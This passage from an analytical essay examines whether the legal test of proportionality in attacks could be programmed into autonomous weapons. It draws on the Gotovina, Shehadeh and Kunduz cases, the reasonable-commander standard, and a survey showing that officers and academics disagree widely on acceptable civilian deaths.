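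A word can be vague even when the thing it describes can be measured exactly. If a city forbids "excessive" noise, inspectors can measure the noise in decibels and still not know exactly where "excessive" begins. A legislature can fix this by setting a decibel limit. A programmer can reduce the risk of excessive attacks by making a weapon hold fire near the borderline, but this will also prevent some lawful attacks.

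Disagreement is a separate problem, because two officers may each have a clear view of how much civilian harm a target justifies and still differ. A programmer who asks both for the right threshold will get two precise answers and will need someone with the authority to choose between them. The next section covers experiments on how far experts disagree.

### Two options and an unknown weight

In an invented example, a commander can attack either of two targets. Attacking target A would bring a military advantage of 8 and an expected civilian harm of 3. Attacking target B would bring an advantage of 5 and an expected harm of 1. The missing quantity is *w*, the number of units of advantage needed to offset one unit of harm. Attacking A scores 8 − 3*w*, attacking B scores 5 − *w*, and doing nothing scores 0.

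| *w* | Score of A | Score of B | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | B |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | B |
| 6 | −10 | −1 | Doing nothing |

The two attacks score the same when 8 − 3*w* = 5 − *w*, or *w* = 1.5. A scores higher below that value, and B scores higher above it. A's score turns negative when *w* exceeds 8/3, or about 2.67, and B's when *w* exceeds 5. A computer could do these calculations instantly if it had *w*. But the law contains no value for *w*, and better sensors would not reveal one, so researchers who propose formulas for machines have to get the weight from somewhere else.

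The ratings of 8 and 5 are also less reliable than they look, because staff officers may agree only that A's target is more important than B's. They could then just as well rate A's target 12 instead of 8, and A would win for any *w* below 3.5. The calculation works only if the size of the gap between ratings is meaningful, and a ranked list of targets gives only their order.

Giving one value absolute priority would avoid the need for *w*. Winter describes rules for automated cars, written by an expert commission for the German government, that put protecting human life ahead of preventing damage to property. A car that follows them needs no exchange rate between lives and property. The proportionality rule cannot give either of its values absolute priority. If civilian life had it, any attack that the attacker expected to kill a civilian would be unlawful, and if military advantage had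 it, no amount of civilian harm would be excessive. The German commission also declined to fix general rules in advance for choosing between one life and another, even though that choice compares values of the same kind, which a choice between lives and military advantage does not. Its reluctance suggests that a common unit would not by itself make people willing to automate such a choice.

### "Excessive" and "outweighs"

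The scores in the table suggest that an attack becomes unlawful as soon as its score is negative. Winter understands the proportionality rule this way, as a requirement that the harm not exceed the gain. He compares the rule with Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, in which an action is right if it produces more pleasure than pain.

The treaty's word "excessive" also allows a more permissive reading than "outweighs", on which an attack is unlawful only if the weighted harm exceeds the advantage by a considerable margin. If *k* is that margin, harm is excessive when *w* × harm is greater than *k* × advantage. If *w* is 3, Option A has a weighted harm of 9 and an advantage of 8. The attack is then unlawful if *k* = 1 but lawful if *k* = 1.5, because the weighted harm would have to exceed 12.

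Dividing both sides by *w* and by the advantage shows that the verdict depends only on whether the ratio of harm to advantage exceeds *k*/*w*. To keep a weapon within the law, a programmer would therefore need only one number, the highest permissible ratio. Even with a long list of correct verdicts, the programmer could at best infer that ratio, but not *w* itself, which the weapon would need to choose the better of two lawful attacks.

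The law does not generally require commanders to choose the attack with the highest score, either. If *w* is 2, B scores higher than A, but A's score is still positive, so both attacks are proportionate even on Winter's reading. The duty to take precautions might require the commander to choose B if the two targets offered a similar military advantage, but advantages of 5 and 8 are arguably not similar. A program that always picked the highest score would sometimes be stricter than the proportionality rule.

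A ratio of civilian losses to military advantage might also be the wrong kind of limit. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, incidental civilian losses should never be extensive, but Wagner holds that even extensive losses can be lawful if the advantage is great enough. If the commentary is right, a program that checked only the ratio would approve some attacks that the law forbids.

The law professors Michael Newton and Larry May, whom Winter quotes, argue that countless people have applied proportionality over generations and have turned it into a "fixed standard". Winter doubts that such a tacit understanding would help machines, because he assumes that people must first turn their judgements into clear rules. Even a system that learned without such rules would need examples in which someone had identified the right answer. If Newton and May are right, courts and inquiries looking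 back at real attacks should be able to supply those examples.

### The shelling of Knin

In August 1995, Croatia launched Operation Storm to retake the Krajina region from Serb forces. General Ante Gotovina commanded the southern part of the offensive, and his artillery shelled Knin and three smaller towns. In April 2011, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) sentenced him to 24 years in prison. Voudouri's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač* reproduces the central finding that Gotovina had joined a plan to remove Serb civilians permanently, largely through unlawful shelling.

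The trial judges relied heavily on a distance of 200 metres. If a shell landed within 200 metres of a military target, they presumed that the gunners had aimed at it. They treated every shell that landed farther away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. The judges used this distance to infer where the gunners were aiming. It was not a numerical threshold for proportionality, because it did not measure how many civilian deaths a target could justify.

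No witness had proposed this figure. A Dutch artillery expert testified that, for guns firing from 14.5 kilometres away, internal factors could move a shell's point of impact by up to 55 metres, and external factors such as wind could each move it by another 18 to 60 metres. The artillery chief of Gotovina's military district gave a range error of 70 to 75 metres for a gun 26 kilometres away. A Canadian officer who had served with the United Nations in Knin considered 400 metres acceptable for a first shot.

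In November 2012, the ICTY (2012) rejected the 200-metre standard on appeal because the trial judges had neither linked it to evidence nor explained it. The trial judges had also applied it to all four towns, although the distance to the guns varied by as much as eight kilometres. The appeal judges were unanimous on this point, according to the ICTY's courtroom summary.

The choice of distance greatly affected how many shells counted as off target. *Hardly the Tadić of Targeting* (Ariav, 2015) notes that the trial established where 154 of more than 1,200 shells landed. Geoffrey Corn, an expert witness for the defence, counted about 57 that fell more than 200 metres from a recognised target. Gotovina's lawyers argued that only 13 fell more than 400 metres away. The prosecutors answered that some had landed 700 or 800 metres from any such target, and that no reasonable margin of error could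 explain this.

The appeal judges held, by three votes to two, that without the standard, and given that some shells in Knin might have been aimed at moving military vehicles, the remaining evidence did not prove unlawful shelling beyond reasonable doubt. They reversed all the convictions of Gotovina and his co-defendant.

The appeal judges wanted a margin of error based on evidence about the guns, the distance and the weather, so none of this implies that judges distrust numbers. A ballistics program could probably have produced a better margin than the trial court did.

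The trial court made one finding about proportionality. Croatian gunners had fired at places where they believed Milan Martić, the president of the Krajina Serbs, might be, including an apartment in the middle of Knin. The judges concluded that the risk to civilians was "excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage", according to the SENSE Center, which documents the tribunal's cases. Gotovina's lawyers disputed this in their appeal brief, published by the ICTY, and described Martić as the "commander-in-chief of Serb forces".

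The ICTY appeal judges agreed that Martić was a lawful target. They criticised the finding because it was not based on "a concrete assessment of comparative military advantage" and because the trial judges had made no findings about the resulting damage or casualties. The second criticism is a little odd, since the rule concerns the harm an attacker should expect, and actual casualties are only indirect evidence of that. The appeal judges then declined to decide whether the attack had been disproportionate.

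A concrete assessment would at least have separated the value of hitting Martić from the chance of hitting him. Suppose, for illustration, that disabling him was worth 8 and that unguided artillery about 25 kilometres away had a one in twenty chance of disabling him. The expected gain would be 0.4, plus the value of any disruption caused by forcing him to move. The defence could have accepted this method and still argued that Martić's position made disabling him worth much more than 8.

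Ariav complains that both courts consistently failed to explain their legal reasoning. They also left the scope of the assessment unsettled. Gotovina objected that he had not been warned that the judges would examine the shelling projectile by projectile instead of as a whole. The trial court declined to rule on the proportionality of the overall attack on Knin.

The case gives only limited support to the argument against automation. Experienced judges had the opportunity to state a threshold for "excessive" and did not, so a programmer cannot take one from their judgements. Newton and May's fixed standard may exist, but it is hard to find in this case. However, the judges also did not describe any weighing that a computer could not have done.

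### The strike on Salah Shehadeh

On 22 July 2002, Israel dropped a one-ton bomb on a house in Gaza City where Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's operational branch, was staying. The bomb killed Shehadeh, his wife, his 15-year-old daughter, another member of Hamas, and people in neighbouring structures. The Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Salah Shehadeh-Special Investigatory Commission*, a summary of an official inquiry, gives the civilian toll as 13 dead and dozens injured. The Palestinian human rights organisation Al Mezan (2011) counted 13 dead besides Shehadeh, including eight children and a two-month-old baby, and 150 injured.

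The commission, which reported in 2011, considered Shehadeh a lawful target. It found that the decision-makers had expected the harm to civilians to be proportionate, but judged the actual harm disproportionate in hindsight. The great majority of the senior officials involved agreed, and told the commission that they would not have carried out the operation if they had foreseen the harm. Most of the civilians died in a garage and huts beside the house, and the intelligence about those structures was incomplete and inconsistent.

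So far this resembles the Mosul strike, where the approving general did not know about the civilians in the building. But besides faulting the intelligence, the commission found that the planners had placed too much weight on striking Shehadeh immediately and too little on the risk to civilians. They had spent a long time and enormous resources finding him, but only a few days on the neighbouring structures. They feared that the opportunity would not return and that collecting more information might expose the operation.

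The estimate of harm therefore depended on how much weight the planners gave to civilian deaths. Planners who care more about possible civilian deaths will spend longer looking for civilians and so produce a better estimate. A program that received the finished estimate and compared it correctly with Shehadeh's importance would have been using a figure that reflected the planners' priorities, and it might have approved the strike for the same reason they did.

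Before the strike, the deputy head of the Israel Security Agency and the army's deputy chief of staff were among the senior officials who voiced objections, reservations or hesitations about the operation as planned. They then accepted their superiors' decision as lawful. They may have given civilian lives more weight than their superiors did, or they may have been less confident in the intelligence. The ministry's summary does not show which, so their dissent is not clear evidence that reasonable people weigh the same facts differently.

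The agreement in hindsight is more striking, because nobody needed a formula to reach it. It still deserves some caution, because the officials could easily say that they would have cancelled the strike, and the alternative was to admit that they would knowingly have killed that many civilians. The Jerusalem Post's *Deaths in 2002 Shehadeh killing came from faulty intel* reports that Yesh Gvul, an Israeli group whose petition had led to the inquiry, called the inquiry's report a whitewash.

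### The rate implicit in commanders' choices

An economist might object that the missing rate, *w*, can be inferred from commanders' decisions, because they trade civilian lives against military advantage whenever they approve or cancel a strike. In the invented example, a commander who chooses A over B acts as if *w* were below 1.5. One who prefers doing nothing to A acts as if *w* were above about 2.67. With enough decisions, an analyst could narrow the range and put the result into a program. Economists similarly estimate the value of preventing a road death from what people pay to reduce small risks.

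The objection defeats the common claim that lives and military gains cannot be compared. A commander who says this and then approves a strike that will probably kill civilians has compared them. The casualty cut-off values that American commanders used in Iraq and Syria make this hard to deny.

Finding the rate is harder than the objection suggests, because the calculation has to use the harm that officials expected at the time. An analyst who used the actual deaths in the Shehadeh strike would conclude that the officials considered 13 civilian deaths acceptable in order to kill him, and most of them said that they did not. The Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs summary includes a recommendation that officials keep a transcript of every meeting at which they decide on a targeted killing. Without such records, an outsider can only guess what the officials expected.

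Cancelled strikes are just as easy to misread. The planners called off the attack on Shehadeh twice because his daughter was in the house. They may only have been comparing a strike now with a strike later, when she might be elsewhere, so the cancellations do not show that they considered her death excessive in relation to the advantage of killing him. On the night of the bombing she was in the house again. If the planners knew that, they had changed either how they weighed her life against that advantage or their view of the alternatives. If they did not know, the strike is not evidence of how much weight they gave her life.

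A commander's choices may not fit any single rate. Someone who chooses A over B on Monday and turns down A on Tuesday, when the facts are the same but A is the only option, has acted as if *w* were both below 1.5 and above 2.67. Software could calculate an average, but it might match neither decision.

Even if an analyst overcame these problems and found a commander whose choices implied a stable *w*, that value would only describe the commander's habits. An officer who gave almost no weight to foreign civilians' lives would have a *w* that was easy to measure and program, but many of the resulting attacks would be unlawful. Before anyone can train a machine on commanders' decisions, someone has to judge which commanders decided well.

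## The reasonable military commander and the role of experience

To judge whether a commander decided well, lawyers usually refer to the reasonable military commander, an imagined officer who is competent, acts in good faith and knows what the real officer could have known. The standard treats an attack as lawful if such an officer could have decided to launch it. If the right answer is whatever a competent commander would decide, then it seems to depend partly on what commanders learn by commanding, which is experience a machine doesn't have.

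### The standard and its sources

In 2000, a committee reported to the ICTY prosecutor on whether NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia called for a criminal investigation. It found proportionality easy to state and hard to apply. Nobody may bomb a refugee camp because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, and a farmer ploughing nearby does not make an ammunition dump immune from attack. For the cases in between, the committee listed questions that the law leaves open, including how much a civilian life counts against a military gain and how much danger commanders must accept for their own troops to spare civilians.

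The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and a commander with combat experience would weigh military advantage against civilian harm in the same way. It also expected commanders with different training, combat experience and national histories to disagree in some close cases. It suggested judging proportionality by the values of the "reasonable military commander", and predicted that in many cases such commanders would agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate. It did not think the prosecutor needed to investigate any of the incidents.

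The committee did not explain why the commander's values should prevail over the lawyer's. Commanders usually know better than lawyers what destroying a target would achieve, but that does not make them experts on how much a stranger's life is worth. Similarly, a surgeon may know the odds of an operation better than anyone and still not be the right person to decide whether the patient should accept them.

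Three years later, the tribunal's judges worded the test differently when they convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo. According to the digest in ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), they asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They referred to a "person" and did not mention a commander's values.

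The Galić test takes account of the attacker's actual situation but also requires care. An officer who overlooks a report of families sheltering in a cellar fails it, but one who made a proper effort to find out and never received such a report does not. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, point out that investigators, too, may consider only the information available when the commander decided.

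The judges applied the test to the shelling of a crowd at a football match, where about half the victims were soldiers. They concluded that when the attack was planned, it was clearly likely to cause excessive civilian harm, so they did not need to decide how many civilian deaths the soldiers' presence could have justified.

Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, describes the standard as relatively subjective, with a significant margin of discretion, and contrasts this with the precise parameters that software needs. In closer cases, two commanders could reasonably reach opposite decisions about the same strike, so the standard is better for ruling out bad decisions than for identifying the best one.

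The reasonable commander standard also assumes that commanders have help. Additional Protocol I requires states to train commanders in the law and make legal advisers available to them. When Switzerland ratified the Protocol in 1982, it accepted the duties of precaution in Article 57 only for officers commanding a battalion or larger unit. The Swiss government evidently doubted that junior officers could carry out these duties, though it later withdrew the reservation.

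Modern operations can strain these assumptions. In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, published an article about an officer who has ninety seconds to approve a strike recommended by software, and a legal adviser who has thirty seconds to advise and has not seen the evidence. The article maintains that the reasonable commander test still applies, but finds no published Australian doctrine on what it requires in such a case. The drafters of the Protocol probably did not envisage legal advice given under these conditions.

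### How experienced people decide

Experience should help a commander most in judging military advantage. An officer who has planned river crossings knows that a bridge engineers promise in two hours often takes five, and may also recognise when an enthusiastic staff is exaggerating a target's importance. A manual can describe these problems, but it cannot easily convey how often they occur.

The best-known account of how this knowledge works comes from Gary Klein, an American psychologist. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire, about their hardest decisions. Klein expected them to compare at least two options, but most said they had compared none and had simply seen what to do. He called his explanation the recognition-primed decision model.

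1. The commander recognises the situation as one of a familiar kind, such as a fire climbing inside a wall.
2. With that recognition comes a sense of which signs matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what people usually do.
3. If events do not match these expectations, the commander looks again and forms a new picture.
4. The commander imagines carrying out the usual response, to see whether it would work here.
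5. If it would, the commander acts. If it has a flaw, the commander repairs it or turns to the next response that comes to mind.

One of Klein's stories illustrates the third step. A lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire. He could not explain what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in a basement he did not know about.

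The model supports the claim that experts know more than they can put into rules, but it fits proportionality less well. At the fourth step, the commander asks whether an action will work, and a strike can work and still cause excessive harm. An experienced officer may well picture dead civilians when imagining the strike, but the model does not explain how many deaths should make the officer stop. A person who takes the first workable option may also miss one that would harm fewer people, and the duty to take precautions requires attackers to look for such options. For planned strikes, staff procedures partly correct this by making analysts compare weapons and times of day.

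### Whether commanders get the feedback they need

Klein admired expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its errors. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough for observable cues to predict what will happen, and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not enough, because people can feel certain when neither condition holds.

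War meets the first condition better than one might expect. Kahneman and Klein cite warfare and poker as activities that are uncertain but still regular, because good moves reliably improve the chances of success. An officer could therefore learn to predict well how an enemy column will react to a broken bridge, and would often find out within hours whether the prediction was right.

Feedback about civilians is much poorer. A drone's camera can show within minutes that a roof has fallen in, but not who was underneath. If Garlasco is right that the Pentagon did not reconcile its predictions with actual deaths for more than twenty years, American commanders had little chance to learn from their errors. Outsiders often cannot provide this feedback either. Lawfare reported that, without serious investigations on the ground in Gaza, some experts warned against firm conclusions about whether a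 particular attack was lawful, even if it had killed a very large number of civilians.

An inquiry can also come too late to be useful as feedback. The commission on the Shehadeh strike reported more than eight years after the bombing. By then, an officer who had misjudged the strike could have made the same mistake in approving many others.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retold the story of a physician who seemed able to spot typhoid before patients had symptoms. His predictions kept coming true because he examined patients' tongues with his fingers without washing his hands in between, and so infected them himself. An officer whose staff record every dead man as an enemy fighter would get similarly flattering feedback.

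An officer could learn only part of the skill from even an accurate count of the dead. An officer who expected 3 deaths and was told that investigators had found 12 would learn that the estimate was bad, but even one who had correctly expected 12 would not learn from the count whether 12 was too many. For that, the officer would need a verdict from someone whose judgement the officer has reason to accept, and such verdicts are rare. Amichai Cohen, an Israeli specialist in international law, notes that in the few cases where international criminal courts convicted defendants of breaking the proportionality rule, the attackers had not taken all the precautions available. He says that no court has convicted anyone because the harm was excessive in itself.

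Kahneman and Klein observed that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others, without noticing where the boundary lies. Commanders may have the same problem. From events, they can learn a great deal about enemy columns and bridges, less about the number of people in a building, and almost nothing about how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies. The argument from experience is therefore strong for judging military advantage but weak for judging whether civilian harm is "excessive", which is the judgement its supporters most want to keep from machines.

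Armies could give commanders better feedback. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, has suggested mock trials about invented attacks to make up for the lack of court judgements. Officers who regularly had to defend their decisions before experienced commanders, lawyers and judges would at least discover when their values were unusual, though they might also adopt the panel's prejudices.

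### An experiment with officers and academics

If experience or expertise taught people where "excessive" begins, experts should give similar answers to the same case. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, tested this with 1,483 people: 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. About 70 per cent of the academics considered themselves qualified to serve on an official inquiry, and the officers had served an average of 17 years.

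All participants read about a war in which State B had invaded State A, without justification, to annex part of its territory. After two weeks, both sides had lost many soldiers and civilians. In one scenario, State A could bomb the enemy's main headquarters, which would have considerable strategic value. In the other, it could bomb a relatively small air base, which would have tactical value. Both targets were near densely populated areas, and the opportunity would probably be gone by the next day. The researchers told participants that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, so that they would judge only proportionality.

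Participants who accepted the target as lawful could answer that the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, permissible almost regardless of how many civilians died, or permissible up to a number of civilian deaths that they named. They could also decline to answer. The researchers varied the order of the scenarios and whether the attack had already happened or was still to come. They also told some participants that about 30 civilians would die, or had died, to test whether that figure influenced the answers.

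The experts understood the principle. Officers and academics mostly named a number, while members of the public who accepted a target as lawful chose fairly evenly among the three answers. The experts also allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, but the public's answers showed no statistically significant difference. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016) describes an earlier experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, in which legally relevant facts also affected judgements about targeted killings.

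But the numbers varied enormously. The table shows the median among people who gave a number, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

| | Public | Officers | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 47.5 (10–100) | 50 (30–200) | 125 (50–500) |
| Air base | 40 (12–100) | 50 (20–100) | 50 (15–100) |

A quarter of the officers who named a number for the headquarters would allow no more than 30 deaths, and another quarter would allow at least 200. The mean of their answers was 11,448 because a few officers named very large numbers. The academics' median for the headquarters was two and a half times the officers' median, and the middle half of their answers covered a wider range. For the air base, the two groups were similar.

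Statman and colleagues proposed a rough test of agreement, that the width of the middle range should be no greater than the median. For the headquarters, the officers' range was 3.4 times the median and the academics' was 3.6 times. No group met the test when the experts were separated by nationality. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with a ratio of 1.15 for the headquarters, and American officers were furthest away, at 5.43. The researchers chose the limit of 1 themselves, but the officers as a whole would also have exceeded a limit of 3 for the headquarters.

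American experts generally allowed more deaths than the others and agreed less with one another. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* emphasises that Israeli officers were less tolerant of civilian deaths than American ones. The committee of 2000 had expected national histories to matter. The treaty's wording is the same for every army, but the difference makes it unclear which army's commander should count as the reasonable one.

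Combat experience did not make a clear difference. This counts against the claim that it teaches commanders how to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, but "combat experience" is a broad category. A captain who has led infantry patrols may have fought in many battles without ever approving an air strike. A better test would compare officers who had approved dozens of strikes with equally senior officers who had approved none.

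The officers did have one possible advantage, since the researchers found no evidence that irrelevant details swayed them. They reported that the figure of 30 influenced the academics, who also gave different answers depending on which scenario came first. The evidence is thin, however, because the order effect among academics was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the estimates for officers were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

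### How much the disagreement proves

In *Unreliable Protection*, the version of the study in the *European Journal of International Law*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) concluded that the results cast doubt on how well the principle protects civilians even when armies try to follow it. Some of the disagreement may be about the military benefit of the attack rather than the value of civilian lives, because the scenarios did not specify how many days the attack would shorten the war by or how many other lives it might save. An officer who imagined the headquarters running the whole invasion could reasonably allow more civilian deaths than one who imagined a spare headquarters taking over within the hour.

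Kremnitzer made this point in a published reply, attributing the spread to different estimates of the advantage, the vagueness of the rule, and opposing moral convictions about killing civilians. The experiment cannot separate these causes. In the terms of the previous section, participants may have disagreed about the military advantage, about *w*, or about how far harm must outweigh advantage before it becomes excessive.

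The conditions also differed from those of real targeting decisions. Each participant answered alone, without a legal adviser or the rules of engagement, and had to name the maximum number of civilian deaths they would accept. Commanders more often approve or reject a strike after being given an estimate of civilian deaths. Among the officers who named a number for the attack on the headquarters, at least three quarters would allow it if it were expected to kill 10 civilians, and fewer than a quarter would if it were expected to kill 1,000. They would be most evenly split at around 50. If most proposed strikes fall well below or above the disputed range, officers will agree much more often than the table suggests. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan think such clear cases are the exception, but they did not have data on real strikes to settle the matter.

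Even with these allowances, the results weaken the claim that commanders have a reliable skill. When 30 and 200 are both ordinary answers, the number of civilians an army is prepared to kill depends a good deal on which officer is on duty. The researchers did not ask the same officer twice, so each one may apply a personal standard consistently. That would be a skill of sorts, but the risk to civilians living near a target would still depend on which officer made the decision.

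Supporters of automation can fairly ask why a machine should have to match an ability that the experiment failed to find. But the same results make it hard to show that a machine judges proportionality well. Engineers can test a tank-recognition program on pictures of known tanks. For proportionality, they would have no set of correct answers to test or train software on. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Sulitzeanu-Kenan had hoped that experts would help find the coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of deaths, but they could not.

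The two difficulties are not quite equal, because the legal standard accepts a range of decisions. A program that never allowed more than 30 deaths in the headquarters scenario would be at least as strict as about three quarters of the officers who named a number, and it would give the same answer every time. The more widely reasonable commanders disagree, the easier it is for a program's decisions to fall within the range of theirs.

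However, the scenario gave participants much of what a commander would have to work out: what the target was, that its value was considerable, and that no gentler method would work. A program that applied a limit of 30 to every headquarters would go wrong if the enemy had half abandoned one. Klein's firefighters were good at noticing such changes, but the experiment did not test whether officers are too.

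Cohen argues that the proportionality rule protects civilians mainly through the decision process. Commanders must gather the intelligence that a reasonable commander would gather, plan to reduce harm, give warnings where possible, leave the decision to whoever knows most about its effects, and investigate afterwards. On this account, a commander can be reasonable without knowing exactly how much civilian harm is proportionate. But software could carry out or check some of these duties, so the argument does not support having a human at every stage.

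*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about the same experiment, goes further. It argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance, and proposes viewing proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character behind it. This could preserve an important role for a conscientious human commander, but it would mean giving up the claim that such commanders reliably reach the same answer.

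### Fear, anger and fatigue

The officers in the experiment were presumably rested and safe, but real commanders may be exhausted and may have lost friends that morning. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, has criticised opponents of autonomous weapons for comparing machines with an idealised human.

The US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team surveyed soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten reported having mistreated civilians or damaged their property unnecessarily, and soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has used these findings to argue that machines, which have neither anger nor an instinct for self-preservation, might behave better than people.

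The survey is stronger evidence about troops on patrol than about the officers who weigh civilian harm. Kicking in a door for no reason is wrong, but it involves no proportionality judgement. A general who approves a strike from a distant headquarters has less cause for fear, and an army can require a second signature when a commander has just suffered losses. Distance and a second signature help least when troops under fire call for air support and someone has to answer within minutes.

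Arkin's point about anger is also complicated because people choose a machine's settings and may be angry when they do. If officials raise the permitted number of civilian deaths the day after a massacre of their own people, the software will apply the higher limit to every strike until somebody changes it, whereas an angry commander may have calmed down by the following week.

Fatigue affects even people who are in no danger. Olsen, Pallesen and Eid (2010) tested Norwegian officer cadets who had slept about two and a half hours a night for five days. The cadets relied much less on moral principles and more on rules than they did when rested. Someone in that condition might apply a casualty limit correctly and overlook the reason it does not fit the situation. A computer does not tire, so there is good reason to let it check a tired officer's work, but applying rules was the part of moral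 reasoning that the cadets could still do when short of sleep.

Emotions can also restrain soldiers. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* that compassion discourages them from killing civilians, and that robots would lack this check. Fear and pity are hard to separate in practice, since both come from being human and living among other people. No one has shown which affects decisions about air strikes more, and the balance probably differs between a pilot watching a family on a screen and a platoon under mortar fire.

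### Loyalty to one's own troops

Commanders feel responsible for their soldiers, and usually ought to. It is hard to say how much extra danger to civilians this responsibility can justify. Suppose that bombing from high altitude would probably kill six civilians, while flying lower would reduce this to two but carry a 1 in 50 chance of losing a two-person crew. The lower flight would save four civilians, with an expected loss of 0.04 crew members. A commander who stays high is valuing each crew member's life more than the lives of 100 civilians, unless losing the aircraft would also have serious military consequences.

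Real commanders have faced the choice in this hypothetical case. NATO aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet for part of the 1999 campaign, and the ICTY committee found that flying out of reach of air defences was not inherently unlawful if commanders took practicable measures to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. The committee did not settle how much danger commanders must accept. Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, also find no clear answer in international law. They note that many states in recent wars have put their soldiers' safety ahead of avoiding civilian casualties.

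Some of the apparent bias is therefore a disagreement about values that the law has not resolved. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan also see a bias, writing that officers and soldiers tend to become more permissive when force seems necessary to protect their own side, and that the duty to consider enemy civilians exists partly to correct this. As a remedy, Kremnitzer proposes that commanders ask how many of their own civilians' deaths they would consider acceptable if the enemy attacked for a similar advantage.

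A machine would not feel loyalty, but its designers would still have to decide how much an aircrew's safety counts. Removing the crew avoids the question, since an uncrewed aircraft can fly low or wait for a better view without risking anyone on board. Remotely piloted drones already make this possible while a human makes the decision.

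## Situational awareness and how long a judgement stays valid

An uncrewed aircraft that waits for a better view gives its commander more time, but this helps only if the commander understands what the camera shows and what is likely to change before the weapon lands. Psychologists call this understanding situational awareness, and much of the case for human commanders assumes that people have it in war and machines do not. But even a commander with excellent situational awareness judges a particular moment, and an autonomous weapon may strike hours later.

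### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Mica Endsley, an American engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, published the standard account of situational awareness in 1995. She divided it into perceiving what is present, understanding what it means for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot has to see another aircraft to work out whether it is hostile or where it will be in a minute, but seeing it is not enough to answer either question.

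Suppose a commander is considering a strike on a lorry parked outside a row of shops. Perceiving means detecting the lorry, the shops and eleven people on the pavement. Understanding means working out that the lorry carries rockets and that the people are queuing for bread. Projecting means predicting whether the lorry and the queue will still be there when the bomb arrives.

Sensors and software are best at perceiving. An infrared camera finds people in the dark, and a program can count them on a hundred streets at once. But roofs and smoke still hide people, and the ICRC warns that weather, time of day and enemy deception can affect a weapon's sensors.

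Understanding is harder because one image often fits several explanations. Eleven people standing in a line could be customers or recruits. Software can supply evidence, for example by tracing where each person came from, but the evidence that settles the matter may have to come from outside the image, such as from a phone call to the baker.

Software predicts some things very well, such as the path of a missile over the next ten seconds. Both software and people are worse at predicting what a crowd will do over the next hour. Even a short delay between judgement and impact matters, because someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about 40 metres in the 30 seconds a bomb might take to fall.

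### The Kunduz airstrike

A German colonel's decision in 2009 shows how a commander can perceive a scene fairly well and still misunderstand it. On 3 September, Taliban fighters in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz river. To free the tankers, the fighters asked nearby villagers to siphon off some fuel, according to Strasbourg Observers (2021), a blog about the European Court of Human Rights. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded a German base in the area, had learned of the hijacking from an informant.

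According to the court's account, reproduced in the ICRC's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, a surveillance aircraft found the tankers at about a quarter past midnight. Its video showed them on the sandbank with several vehicles and many people nearby. Klein had questions passed to the informant through an interpreter, and at about half past twelve the informant reported that armed insurgents had partly emptied the tankers and that no civilians were there. His description matched the video.

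The match between the video and the informant's account was weaker evidence than it seemed. The video could confirm what the informant said about tankers and vehicles, which are easy to see from the air. But villagers collecting fuel would have looked much the same as insurgents, so Klein had only the informant's word that everyone on the sandbank was an insurgent.

The surveillance aircraft ran low on fuel and left at 12.48 a.m. At about 1 a.m. Klein declared "troops in contact", although his troops had not literally met the enemy, according to the ICRC's extract. Two American jets then arrived, and their pilots offered to fly low over the sandbank first, which might have scattered the crowd, but Klein declined. The jets bombed the tankers shortly before 2 a.m.

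JURIST's *Europe rights court* (2021) gives an estimate of 80 civilians killed, while Just Security puts the number killed and injured at around a hundred. Klein may have thought he had little time, since Common Dreams (2021) reports that he feared the Taliban would use the tankers as mobile bombs. But the tankers were still stuck when he gave the order, so there was probably time for a low pass.

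German federal prosecutors dropped their investigation of Klein in April 2010. According to a summary on the legal research site Lexploria, they found no grounds to hold him criminally liable. They accepted that he had believed only insurgents were present, and noted that he had the informant called several times to check. They also said that even if Klein had expected several dozen civilian deaths, these would not have been disproportionate to the military advantage. Several dozen is roughly the median limit that officers in the experiment set for an enemy headquarters, but Klein's target was two stuck tankers and the fighters around them.

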